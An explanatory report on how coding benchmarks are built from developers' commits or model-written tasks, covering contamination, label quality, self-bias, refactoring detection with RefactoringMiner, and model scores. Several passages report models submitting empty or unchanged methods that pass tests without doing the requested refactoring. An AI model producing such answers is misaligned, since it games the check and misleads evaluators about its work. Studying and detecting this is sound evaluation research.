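# Coding benchmarks built from human commits and from model-written tasks: contamination, bias and label quality

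## What a coding benchmark task consists of and who can write each part

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, with a procedure for grading the answers, that researchers use to measure how well language models write and change software. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text and code to produce more of it. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a new model, and outsiders use these scores to judge how fast the technology is improving.

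Each task needs a known answer, or at least a reliable way to recognise one. Some designers take tasks from the commit history of real software projects, where developers have already made a change and checked that it works. Others have a language model propose a change, introduce a bug or write the solution. The choice affects what a score means, but many benchmarks combine both approaches, as the parts of a single task show.

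### A small change and its record

Suppose a shop's software contains this Python function:

```python
def print_receipt(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price * item.quantity
    print("Customer:", order.customer)
    print("Total:", total)
```

A developer who needs the total somewhere else moves the calculation into a function of its own:

```python
def order_total(order):
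    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price * item.quantity
    return total

def print_receipt(order):
    total = order_total(order)
    print("Customer:", order.customer)
    print("Total:", total)
```

Customers get exactly the same receipt as before. Programmers call this kind of change a refactoring. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines it as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". This one is called Extract Method. A method is a function that belongs to a class of objects.

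The developer saves the change as a commit. According to GitHub's *Commits*, a commit records what changed, when, and who changed it, along with a short message such as "Extract order_total from print_receipt". In many projects the commit then goes into a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how colleagues comment on it line by line, automated checks run, and someone merges it. If the developer had also changed how the shop rounds its prices, the commit would be tangled, meaning that it combined unrelated changes, and the refactoring would no longer be pure.

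One of those automated checks is usually a set of tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. Here a test might create an order for two pens at 3 euros each, print the receipt and look for "Total: 6". This test passes both before and after the change, which is good evidence that the change preserved the software's behaviour, at least for orders like this one. It would also pass if the developer had done nothing, so it can't show whether the developer made the change.

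Checking whether the refactoring happened requires looking at the code itself. Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it, often by working on an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the code's grammatical structure. The old version's tree has one function node, with an assignment, a loop and two print calls beneath it. In the new tree, the loop sits under a second function node, and `print_receipt` calls that function instead. A program can compare the two trees and recognise an Extract Method refactoring. This check is needed in practice. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of Java refactorings, reports that language models sometimes produced empty methods that passed the tests and failed only the syntax-tree check.

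### How SWE-bench turns a resolved issue into a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method for making tasks from such records. The method starts with an issue, a ticket in which somebody reports a bug or asks for a feature, and the pull request that resolved it.

One of their tasks, numbered django-11099, concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead. The developer who took the ticket found that `^` and `\A` behave alike here, so kept `^` and replaced only `$` with `\Z`.

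The starting code for the task is Django just before this fix, and the description comes from the issue. The gold patch, or reference solution, consists of the pull request's changes outside the test files. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the patch, which changes one line in each of two validators.

The remaining part of a task is its tests, which fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the starting code and pass once the gold patch is applied. For example, a later version of Django's tests, reproduced in Debian's *test_validators.py*, includes "trailingnewline" followed by a line break in its list of names to reject. The test fails with the old pattern, which accepts that name, and passes with the new pattern, which rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the patch, and they guard against a fix that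 breaks something else. Django's tests of minimum password length, in the same file, could serve this purpose.

A model receives the issue text and the starting code but not the tests. It returns a patch, which counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes. Nobody compares the patch with the gold patch, so Grosse's version with `\A` should do as well as the developer's.

Most pull requests cannot become tasks of this kind. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that edited test files. For each candidate, their pipeline installed the old version of the project, added the new tests and ran them, applied the gold patch, and ran the tests again. It discarded candidates if any step failed or if no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about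 one pull request in forty. The typical task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether a model has fixed the problem.

The task description includes the issue's title and body, plus comments written before the pull request's first commit, since later discussion might give the solution away. The designers also set out to discard tasks whose tests call a function that only the gold patch introduces, because nobody could guess its name from the issue.

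These rules exclude the receipt example. A pure refactoring does not change behaviour, so a test of behaviour passes both before and after it instead of going from failing to passing. A test that calls `order_total` directly would fail at first, but only because the name does not exist yet, which is grounds for discarding the task. Refactoring benchmarks therefore need another way to recognise a correct answer.

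When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed, was 80.9%. OpenAI had by then stopped reporting its own results on SWE-bench Verified, citing contamination and faulty tests.

### Six parts and their authors

The SWE-bench recipe separates naturally into six parts, and the same six exist in any coding task, however its designers made it:

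1. the choice of change, meaning what there is to fix, add or restructure;
2. the starting code;
3. the description that the model reads;
4. the solution;
5. the tests or other checks;
6. the filter that keeps or drops the task.

Each part can come from a developer, a rule-based program or a language model. In SWE-bench, developers and users supplied the first five parts, and a program did most of the filtering. Two later projects combine the parts very differently.

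*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 refactoring tasks that each touch several files, and describes them as handcrafted. OpenAI's GPT-4o read files from nine Python projects and suggested places to refactor. People discarded the suggestions that were unworkable or affected only one file. Experienced programmers then wrote the solutions, tests that inspect the syntax tree, and a short instruction for each task. A language model rewrote each instruction into a vaguer version and a more detailed one.

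*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of about 50,000 tasks for training models, but its methods apply equally well to benchmarks. It plants bugs in working code. In one method, a program makes random edits to a function's syntax tree, such as removing a condition. In another, a language model is given only a function's header and documentation and writes a new body. The pipeline keeps the new body if it breaks one of the project's existing tests, as about 35% did.

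| Part | SWE-bench | RefactorBench | SWE-smith (rewritten functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of change | Project's users and developers | GPT-4o suggests, people select | Language model, through its own mistakes |
| Starting code | Project's developers | Project's developers | Project's developers, except for one function by the model |
| Description | Users and developers, in the issue | Programmers for one version, a model for two | Language model |
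| Solution | Project's developers | Programmers working on the benchmark | Project's developers: the original function |
| Tests or checks | Project's developers | Programmers working on the benchmark | Project's developers |
| Filter | Program | People and GPT-4o | Program |

The usual labels, such as "real" and "synthetic", don't fit this table well. Most people would call the SWE-smith tasks synthetic, even though their solutions and tests come entirely from the project's own developers, unlike those of the handcrafted RefactorBench. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training datasets marks most entries as either real or synthetic but marks SWE-smith as "Both". In one of their methods, a language model undoes an old pull request in the current version of a project, so a developer chose the change and a model produced the broken code.

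Human and model work can also be combined in other ways. *CodeTaste*, a refactoring benchmark, starts from large changes that developers made, which a language model helps to select, and adds generated descriptions and static-analysis rules (*CodeTaste*, 2026). In BugPilot, which *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) summarises, an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) tries to add a feature, and the designers keep any bugs it introduces, which arguably nobody chose.

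Here, a task is commit-mined if its starting code and gold patch come from a real commit, and model-written if a language model chose the change, planted the defect or wrote the solution. SWE-bench and CodeTaste are commit-mined. SWE-smith's rewritten functions are model-written, and so is RefactorBench, because GPT-4o proposed the changes.

### Contamination, label quality and self-bias

Contamination is a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks, their solutions or closely related text. Suppose the receipt commit went public in March. A model with a training cut-off in June, meaning that its training data includes nothing later, may have read the commit. If so, it can produce `order_total` partly from memory when a benchmark presents the old function. A model with a January cut-off has to work out the change, so if both models pass, only the January model's pass is clear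 evidence of skill. OpenAI compares contamination to letting students see an exam's questions and answers in advance, since they may not memorise them but will do better than students who have not seen them.

The label of a task is everything that determines whether an answer counts as correct: the gold patch, the tests and any other checks. Label quality is how reliably the label accepts correct answers to the task as stated and rejects wrong ones. Suppose the description reads "move the calculation of the total into its own function" and a hidden test calls `order_total`. A model that names its function `compute_total` follows the description but fails the test. This is a specification gap, a requirement that the hidden tests enforce but the description neither states nor implies. The opposite failure occurs if the only test checks the printed receipt, because a model that changes nothing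 would pass.

Self-bias is the tendency of a benchmark written by a model to score that model higher than other benchmarks do. Suppose model A solves 70% of a benchmark it wrote, but 58% and 62% of similar benchmarks written by models B and C. Its average on those two is 60%, so its self-bias is 10 percentage points. The comparison is needed because a high score on its own tasks might just mean that A is good. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) do essentially the same subtraction with rankings instead of percentages, but they measured self-bias on translation and chat, not code.

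### The designers' dilemma

Real commits are attractive because somebody needed the change and a project accepted it. They are also public, so training data gathered from open-source projects is likely to include them. Because the people who wrote them weren't designing a test, the accompanying text can give away the answer. Grosse's ticket, for example, contains a working replacement for the faulty pattern. Strict filtering removes some unsuitable material, but Gautam and colleagues argue that it also skews the styles of task that remain. One filtering recipe keeps only one pull request in forty and no pure refactoring, which supports their argument.

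A language model can write new tasks after any given training cut-off, in whatever style the designer wants, and nobody has to publish them. But the tasks reflect the model's habits. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which also has a model rewrite functions from scratch, notes that the model falls back on common patterns and often misses edge cases such as empty lists. The resulting bugs will cluster in the kinds of cases that model tends to miss. Xu and colleagues built SWE-Refactor from developers' commits partly to keep it free from "LLM-induced hallucinations or bias".

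A newly written task can also have a solution that is already public. When a model plants a bug in a public project, the correct answer is the original function, which may have been online for years. RefactorBench avoids this because its programmers wrote new solutions and kept them unpublished. But they also used GPT-4o to confirm that a language model could make each core edit, so GPT-4o's abilities helped determine which refactorings could become tasks.

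## Extracting pure refactorings from Java commits with static analysis

To keep model bias out of SWE-Refactor, Xu and colleagues built it without a language model, and they criticise RefactorBench for using one. Their rule-based programs search the history of Java projects for refactorings, discard those that developers mixed with other changes, and check the rest by compiling the code and running its tests.

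The result, published in February 2026, is a set of 1,099 tasks. But this approach has its own bias, because the same program finds the refactorings and grades the models' answers. A refactoring it cannot recognise never becomes a task, and a model that produces one gets no credit.

### Four steps from commit to task

The raw material is 18 Java projects with 149,836 commits between them. They include Guava, a general-purpose library from Google, and JUnit, a framework for writing tests. Xu and colleagues made sure that each project would compile, fixing build problems by hand where necessary. The rest of the process is automatic:

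1. RefactoringMiner, a program that detects refactorings, compares the code before and after each commit. It reports the type and location of every refactoring it recognises.
2. PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, discards refactorings that come with a bug fix or another change in behaviour. The pipeline also drops all but six types of refactoring.
3. Eclipse JDT, a toolkit for analysing Java code, adds context for the model: the surrounding class, its parent and child classes, the methods that call the target method and the methods it calls.
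4. A script compiles the project and runs its tests. JaCoCo, a tool that records which lines the tests execute, shows whether any test runs the refactored code. If none does, the script drops the task.

When a refactoring moves code to another class, the script also checks that the class existed before the commit, because a model could hardly guess the name a developer chose for a new class.

The coverage check in step 4 is limited because a test can run code without checking its result. In the receipt example, a test that checks only the customer's name would still execute the lines that add up the total, and JaCoCo would count them as covered.

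The pipeline yields about one task for every 136 commits. Guava supplies 300 of the 1,099 tasks, or 27%, while four of the other projects together supply only 18. A model that does well on Guava's style of code will therefore do well on a large part of the benchmark.

Of the tasks, 922 are atomic, meaning they require one kind of refactoring: Extract Method, Move Method (which puts a method in a different class) or Inline Method (which replaces calls to a method with its contents and deletes the method). The other 177 are compound and combine two kinds, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class.

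### How RefactoringMiner recognises an extracted method

*A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis* (2018) lists several ways to find refactorings, including searching commit messages, observing developers and comparing versions of the code. Commit messages are easy to search but unreliable. A search for the word "refactor" would miss the receipt commit, whose message is "Extract order_total from print_receipt". RefactoringMiner compares the code and doesn't use the message.

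Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), in *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool*, explain how the program does this. One of their examples is a commit from Alluxio, a data storage system. Alluxio's method `allocateBlock()` chooses a storage directory for a new block of data. The old version contained this loop twice, once for a search through all tiers of storage and once for a search through a single tier:

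```java
for (StorageDir dir : tier.getStorageDirs()) {
    if (dir.getAvailableBytes() >= maxFreeBytes) {
        maxFreeBytes = dir.getAvailableBytes();
        candidateDir = dir;
    }
}
```

The developer moved the duplicated code into a new method, `getCandidateDirInTier()`, and put a call to it in each of the two places.

RefactoringMiner parses both versions into syntax trees and first pairs the classes and methods whose signatures have not changed. A method's signature is its name and parameter types. `allocateBlock()` kept its signature, so RefactoringMiner pairs its old and new versions.

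Next, the program matches the statements inside the pair. It starts with leaf statements, such as `candidateDir = dir;`, which contain no other statements. It then matches composite statements, such as loops and conditions, based partly on how many of the statements inside them already match.

Some statements from the old `allocateBlock()` have no good counterpart in the new version, and the new class has an additional method, `getCandidateDirInTier()`. RefactoringMiner compares the unmatched statements with this method. The loop, the condition and the two assignments all have counterparts there, and `allocateBlock()` now calls the method, so RefactoringMiner reports an Extract Method refactoring. Because there are two calls, it makes the comparison twice, using the position of each call to determine which copy of the loop to compare, and reports two refactorings.

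The program then compares the still unmatched methods across all the changed files to detect Move Method. This step is essential to SWE-Refactor because 587 of its 1,099 tasks involve moving code to another class.

RefactoringMiner matches two single statements only if replacing parts of one with the corresponding parts of the other makes them identical. Suppose the Alluxio developer had also renamed `dir` to `directory`. Replacing one name with the other makes `candidateDir = dir;` and `candidateDir = directory;` identical, so the statements match, and the replacement is evidence of a renamed variable. RefactoringMiner then checks that the same replacement makes sense in the rest of the class.

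The rule is looser for whole methods, where the matched statements only have to outnumber the unmatched ones. An extracted method with six statements from the old code and three new ones still qualifies. RefactoringMiner can therefore find refactorings in commits where the developer also changed other things, but a refactoring it detects may not be pure.

### How a purity check works

*Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) points out that renaming a method forces developers to edit every line that calls it, and that these edits don't change what the program does. But a developer may also fix a bug on one of those lines. A refactoring detector reports the renaming in both cases, and its report doesn't show whether the rest of the line changed in a way that affects the program's behavior.

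According to Xu and colleagues, PurityChecker follows each original statement through the refactoring to determine whether the developer moved, modified or replaced it. It then tests these changes against a set of purity rules.

In the Alluxio commit, extraction accounts for the two removed loops, the new method and the two calls to it, so a purity check can accept those changes. However, `allocateBlock()` also contains new code. The refactoring is pure if this code only passes on the result of the call, but impure if it changes which directory Alluxio chooses, for example by stopping at the first tier with enough space. RefactoringMiner reports the same two Extract Method refactorings in both cases.

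### How many impure tasks remain

Xu and colleagues report that PurityChecker has an average precision of 95% and a recall of 88%, meaning that about 95% of the refactorings it labels pure are pure, and that it finds about 88% of all pure refactorings. At that precision, about 55 of the 1,099 tasks should be impure.

Their own inspection suggests that far fewer tasks are impure. They checked 200 randomly chosen tasks by hand and found no impure ones. If 5% of all tasks were impure, the chance of drawing 200 clean ones would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 30,000. The highest rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 1.5%, or 16 tasks in the whole benchmark.

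One likely reason for the difference is that the compilation and test step removed many of the impure refactorings that PurityChecker had let through. The inspectors, who were checking their own benchmark, may also have overlooked some subtle changes in behaviour.

*Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) gives a less favourable figure for automatic filtering. Its Java commits had passed automatic checks that both versions compiled, the tests were unchanged, and the tests ran the modified code. The researchers then read the remaining commits and rejected 62 as impure, leaving 481. At that impurity rate of 11.4%, a sample of 200 would contain about 23 impure cases. The comparison with SWE-Refactor is rough, because the study judged whole commits and used different automatic checks. Still, it suggests that compiling and testing are not enough, and that PurityChecker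 contributes a good deal to SWE-Refactor's clean result.

RefactoringMiner's own accuracy is less clear, because Xu and colleagues give two different pairs of figures. Their introduction gives a precision of 98% and a recall of 91%, citing two papers on RefactoringMiner and the thesis on PurityChecker together. Later they give 99% and 94%, citing only the 2020 paper on RefactoringMiner 2.0. The first version, from 2018, scored 98% and 87%, so the introduction's figures don't match that version either. The later pair is better to use because it at least refers to a single version of one program.

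How researchers measured the two pairs matters more than the choice between them. The test collection for version 2.0 contains 7,226 confirmed refactorings from 536 commits, according to *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026). Building such a collection is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the refactorings in a commit. *RefModel* (2025) describes an evaluation that used every correct detection by at least one tool as its answer key, so a refactoring that all the tools missed would not lower any tool's recall.

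Existing detectors have done worse on other test collections. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *An Automated Approach to Discovering Software Refactorings by Comparing Successive Versions*, tested a new detector on 400 commits from 20 projects. It produced 57.4% fewer false detections than the best existing approach and improved recall by 18.4%. A recall gain that large is possible only if the existing approach missed many of the refactorings in those commits.

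Some of the false detections involve changes in behaviour. *RefFilter* (2025), a study of conflicts between developers' changes, found 17 cases where RefactoringMiner reported a change in the type of a class field, a category for which its published precision is 100%. In one case, the developer had replaced a class from a widely used JSON library with a class from a different library, and the two may well behave differently. SWE-Refactor avoids this problem because it excludes type changes.

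### What the detector leaves out

Low recall affects which refactorings the benchmark covers, but it does not make the existing tasks wrong. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, investigated what RefactoringMiner fails to recognise, using 100 pairs of Java methods from open-source projects. The methods in each pair have different code but give the same output for any input.

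For each pair, they ran RefactoringMiner, applied the refactorings it reported to one method, and measured how much closer this brought it to the other:

explained share = 1 − (remaining difference ÷ original difference)

The differences were measured in tokens, the individual words and symbols of the code. If two methods differ by 50 tokens and the refactorings reduce the difference to 40, the explained share is 20%.

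That was also the average across the 100 pairs. When the researchers first gave the methods and their parameters the same names, and then ran RefactoringMiner repeatedly until it found nothing more, the average rose to 33.9%. They then compiled a list of 67 further operations that preserve behaviour and applied them by hand, which raised it to 77.5%. These operations include:

- replacing nested conditions with early exits from the method;
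- changing one kind of loop into another;
- rewriting `!(a && b)` as `!a || !b`.

These figures probably overstate what RefactoringMiner misses in real commits, because two methods that happen to do the same thing tend to differ more than the old and new versions of one method. A few of the 67 operations, such as adding code that never runs, also would not improve a program. But the list does show that RefactoringMiner is good at detecting code that developers move or rename, and weaker when they rewrite the logic inside a method.

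RefactoringMiner also misses refactorings that developers spread over several commits, because it examines each commit separately. In an example from *RefFilter*, a developer added a method that returns a field's value in one commit and made other code use this method in a later one. RefactoringMiner did not recognise the later change as part of a refactoring.

The purity requirement excludes still more refactorings. For *Why We Refactor?*, Silva, Tsantalis and Valente (2016) monitored Java projects on GitHub and asked developers why they had just refactored their code. Xu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that developers refactor mostly because of new features and bug fixes, and less often just to tidy up. An analysis by Aalizadeh, which Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite, also supports this. In 41% of about 346,000 Extract Method refactorings, the developer extracted code to reuse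 it elsewhere in the same commit. The developer of the receipt program likewise needed the total somewhere else. If the commit also adds the new feature that uses the total, it is not a pure refactoring. SWE-Refactor therefore contains mostly refactorings that developers do as a separate job, which are easier to grade but less typical of their work.

RefactoringMiner can detect 102 types of refactoring, but SWE-Refactor uses only six, all of which concern single methods. Xu and colleagues left out larger changes, such as splitting a class in two, because these are rarer and developers often combine them with bug fixes. The restriction to Java comes partly from the tools. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis argue that accurate matching requires knowledge of the programming language, such as how its methods call each other and how its classes inherit. A Python version of the benchmark would need a detector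 built with equally detailed knowledge of Python.

### Grading with the same detector

For each task, a model receives the target method, the surrounding class, information about callers and the type of refactoring to perform. Its answer passes if the project compiles, all the tests pass and RefactoringMiner detects the requested refactoring. Xu and colleagues also measure how closely the answer resembles the developer's code, but this does not affect whether it passes.

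The RefactoringMiner check catches answers that would pass the tests, such as the empty methods that Xu and colleagues found among the failures of a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. RefactoringMiner does not report an Extract Method when the new method is empty, because there are no statements to match with the old code.

In the published results, DeepSeek-V3 produced 554 answers that compiled and passed the tests, but RefactoringMiner found the requested refactoring in only 457 of them. On tests alone, its score would have been 50.4% instead of 41.6%. For the older GPT-3.5, the check reduces the number of successes from 199 to 82, so more than half of the answers that passed the tests did not contain the requested refactoring as RefactoringMiner defines it.

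Some of the rejected answers may have been reasonable refactorings that RefactoringMiner failed to detect. Suppose a model extracts the calculation of the receipt's total and also rewrites the loop as a single expression. The result may be correct and easy to read, but few of the original statements remain for RefactoringMiner to match. The developer's solution cannot be rejected for this reason, because RefactoringMiner had to detect it before it could become a task.

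*RefModel* reports on a survey of 53 developers from popular Java projects, who compared the behaviour of detectors such as RefactoringMiner with that of Eclipse, a code editor with built-in refactoring commands. Most preferred Eclipse's version of the refactoring in four of six scenarios.

This problem lowers DeepSeek-V3's score by at most 8.8 percentage points, even if all 97 answers that passed the tests but failed the RefactoringMiner check were good refactorings. The true effect is probably much smaller, since some of those answers will have been incomplete or empty.

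The evaluation can also accept wrong answers. Xu and colleagues say the RefactoringMiner check also ensures that an answer contains no other functional changes, but RefactoringMiner was not designed to do this, which is why they needed PurityChecker to select the tasks. A model that extracts the right method but also introduces a small bug will pass unless one of the project's tests catches the bug.

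### Scores as of February 2026

Xu and colleagues tested nine models, most of them already old when the paper was published. The version of GPT-4o-mini they used dates from July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest overall at 41.6%, followed by GPT-4o-mini at 39.9%. The six smaller models, all specialised for code, solved at most 12 tasks each. In a sample of failures by one of these six, CodeLLaMa-7B, the main cause was not following the required answer format, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to refactor.

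| Refactoring | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract Method | 441 | 301 (68%) | 259 (59%) |
| Inline Method | 71 | 50 (70%) | 53 (75%) |
| Move Method | 410 | 76 (19%) | 92 (22%) |
| Extract and Move Method | 142 | 30 (21%) | 33 (23%) |
| Move and Rename Method | 21 | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| Move and Inline Method | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models struggle with compound refactorings and with changes that involve several files. In the table, the number of files seems to matter more, since both models do about as badly on Move Method, which is atomic, as on Extract and Move Method, which is compound.

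The wording of the tasks may explain some of the failures. Move Method and Move and Rename Method share a template that tells the model to "apply move method refactoring". A separate field names the operation, but the instruction does not include a new name for the method. The template also requires the moved method to be public and static (callable from other code without creating an object first), whether or not the developer made it so.

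GPT-4o-mini improved considerably when Xu and colleagues used it in a system with one role for writing code and another for reviewing it. The system solved 579 tasks (52.7%), and its successes on Extract and Move Method rose from 33 to 115. However, the reviewer ran RefactoringMiner on each draft and passed on the results, and the same program graded the final answers. The improvement may therefore reflect both better refactoring and revisions to fit what RefactoringMiner accepts.

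The strongest result comes from GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI model that Xu and colleagues ran as an agent with access to the whole project. It solved 151 (75.5%) of a sample of 200 tasks, in which half the tasks had at most ten lines of executable code and half had more. This is not directly comparable with DeepSeek-V3's 41.6%, because DeepSeek-V3 was tested on all 1,099 tasks and saw only selected parts of each project.

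Codex solved 138 of 167 atomic tasks (82.6%) but only 13 of 33 compound ones (39.4%). The 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 88% for atomic tasks and about 25% to 56% for compound tasks, where it is wider because there are so few of them. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

Codex had less trouble moving code between classes than the older models did. It must have solved at least 45 of the 74 Move Method tasks, even if it solved all 93 Extract Method and Inline Method tasks in the sample. In most of its failures, Codex carried out only part of a compound refactoring or made a different change from the one requested. The benchmark counts both as wrong. An incomplete refactoring is clearly a failure, but a different change might still have improved the code.

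## Turning large commits into tasks with a language model's help

Developers also make changes far larger than the single-method refactorings in SWE-Refactor. For example, they may split a package into five or replace a library that 178 files use. Such changes rarely fit a fixed list of types, but *CodeTaste* (ICML 2026) can include them because a language model writes a new set of checks for each commit.

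The developers of each project still decide what to change and write the starting code, the solution and the tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the task description, installs the software needed to run the tests, and writes the additional checks. So although the tasks are mined from commits, a model writes much of the label.

### From 5,000 commits to 100 tasks

The search covers GitHub projects with at least 90 stars and commits that edit at least 45 files. It ranks the commits by the words in their messages. "Deduplicate" is a strong sign of refactoring and "reorganize" a weaker one. It excludes commits whose messages contain "fix" or "lint", and keeps the 5,000 highest-ranked commits for the next stage.

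The next step removes commits that are no longer public, mostly edit documentation, or are extreme in size. It also compresses each diff, the record of added and removed lines. Repetitive text compresses well, so a diff that shrinks to a small fraction of its size probably comes from a search and replace. The pipeline ranks such diffs low. About 1,000 commits remain.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then scores each commit's message and diff, and the pipeline keeps the 160 highest-scoring commits. The diff counts three times as much as the message. A diff gains up to 1 point for looking like a complex refactoring and loses up to 0.6 for mixing in features or bug fixes, the largest of five penalties. The pipeline therefore relies on a model to judge how purely a commit refactors, rather than on explicit rules like PurityChecker's.

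The designers ran this procedure once each for pull requests merged in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and once on a separate archive of GitHub activity. Of the 640 resulting candidates, they kept the first 100 whose rules and test environments passed checks. They stopped at 100 because a single attempt at one of these refactorings often costs more than $10.

The 100 tasks come from 87 projects in six programming languages. The developers changed an average of 91.5 files and 2,605 lines per task, compared with 4.3 files in RefactorBench. A few very large commits raise these averages, and the *CodeTaste* project page gives medians of 73 files and 1,515 lines.

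### Running the tests

Sonnet 4.5 has 90 minutes and a budget of $5 to get each project running and write a script that runs its tests. The pipeline accepts the result if the script runs at least ten tests and at least 30% of them pass, both before and after the developers' change. It then deletes the project's commit history and restricts internet access, so that a model attempting the task cannot look up the solution.

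The 30% threshold is low, but the grading allows for tests that were already failing. The designers run the tests five times each on the old code and the developers' new code, and record the lowest number of passes and the highest number of failures. A model's answer must have at least that many passes and no more than that many failures. Because this rule checks only how many tests pass and fail, not which ones, an answer that breaks one test and repairs another can still pass.

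### Rules that recognise a refactoring

Sonnet 4.5 also writes rules for OpenGrep, a static-analysis tool that searches a program's syntax tree for patterns. In an example from *CodeTaste*, the pattern `$THEME.colors.$PROP` finds places where a program reads a colour from a theme. `$THEME` and `$PROP` stand for any name.

The pattern matches `theme.colors.secondary` directly. It also matches `themeColors.primary` if an earlier line assigned `theme.colors` to `themeColors`, because OpenGrep can follow values across lines within a file. A text search for `theme.colors.` would miss that case.

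Each rule must match the code on one side of the developers' commit and not on the other:

- An additive rule describes a pattern that the refactoring introduces. It has at least one match in the new code and none in the old code.
- A reductive rule describes a pattern that the refactoring removes. It has at least one match in the old code and none in the new code.

One task comes from gqlgen, a library for the programming language Go. The type `interface{}` accepts any value, and Go 1.18 introduced `any` as a shorter name for it. The developers of gqlgen switched to the new name throughout the project. The task has 73 reductive rules, which check for the old name in places such as function parameters and return types, and 17 additive rules, which check for the new one.

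Two formulas turn the rules and tests into a score:

instruction following = (additive rules with a match + reductive rules without a match) ÷ all rules

alignment = pass × instruction following

Here, "pass" is 1 if the answer passes the tests and 0 otherwise. When Sonnet 4.5 attempted the gqlgen task from a short hint, its answer matched all 17 additive rules but left code that matched 6 of the 73 reductive rules. It therefore satisfied 67 reductive rules, and its instruction-following score was (17 + 67) ÷ 90 = 93.3%. Its alignment score would be 93.3% if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed.

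An answer that fails the tests can score zero even if it follows nearly every rule. On a task from Mockito, a Java testing library, Sonnet 4.5 followed 99% of the rules, but its alignment score was zero because its search-and-replace commands left code that would not build. An answer that changes nothing also scores zero, even though it passes the tests, because the old code matches every reductive rule and no additive rule.

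Each rule is scored as pass or fail, however many matches it has, which can make the overall score too high or too low. For a task from Bytebase, a database tool, Sonnet 4.5 edited 43 files where the developers had edited 51, and still scored 100% for instruction following. For AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line program, it switched 144 of 178 test files to a different testing library but scored only 15.6%. One likely reason is that the other 34 files still used the old library, and a single leftover use is enough to fail a reductive rule.

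### Keeping the rules from copying the developers' patch

A model that has read the gold patch might write rules that only the gold patch can satisfy. Sonnet 4.5 therefore writes the rules from the task description and the old code. It can submit a rule and get back the number of matches in the old code and in the new code, but it cannot browse the new code.

The protection is incomplete because Sonnet 4.5 sees the patch when it writes the description. Names the developers chose can pass from the patch into the description, and from there into the rules. For example, the description of a task from Boa, a JavaScript engine, lists method names such as `get_register()`. Rules that use such names are fair to a model that receives the description, but unfair in the part of the evaluation that withholds it.

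As a second safeguard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the additive rules to find those that enforce arbitrary choices, such as a particular name, and the designers filtered the rules accordingly. A human expert checked 30 randomly selected rules and agreed with Gemini on 24 of them, or 80%:

| Expert's view | Gemini kept the rule | Gemini removed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 14 | 1 |
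| Arbitrary | 5 | 10 |

Gemini seldom removed a good rule but kept a third of the arbitrary ones. Of the 19 rules it kept, 5 (26%) were arbitrary, but the sample is so small that the true share could be from about 12% to 49%.

The effect on scores is limited because most rules are reductive. The March 2026 preprint gives an average of about 30 additive and 63 reductive rules per task, while the later poster for *CodeTaste* gives 81 rules in total. If the filter explains the whole difference, about 18 additive rules remain per task. Around 5 of those, or 6% of all rules, would be arbitrary.

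### Results with full instructions and with a hint

The designers tested five models on two versions of each task. The instructed version includes the full description, which averages about 1,900 characters. The open version averages 38 characters and names only an area to improve. For Mockito, it reads "Improve internal organization and naming".

Models attempted the open version in three ways. In direct mode, the model starts editing at once. In plan mode, it writes a plan, then carries it out in a fresh session. In oracle mode, it writes five plans, and Sonnet 4.5, which has the full description, picks the one closest to what the developers did.

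| Average alignment score | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, plan | Open, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With full instructions, GPT-5.2 led largely because it broke fewer projects. Its answers passed the tests on 76% of tasks, compared with 43% for Sonnet 4.5, which relied more on broad search-and-replace commands. GPT-5.2 might have scored higher with a larger budget, since it reached the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 had written the descriptions and rules, but any advantage this gave it was not enough to put it ahead, and it scored less than half as much as GPT-5.2.

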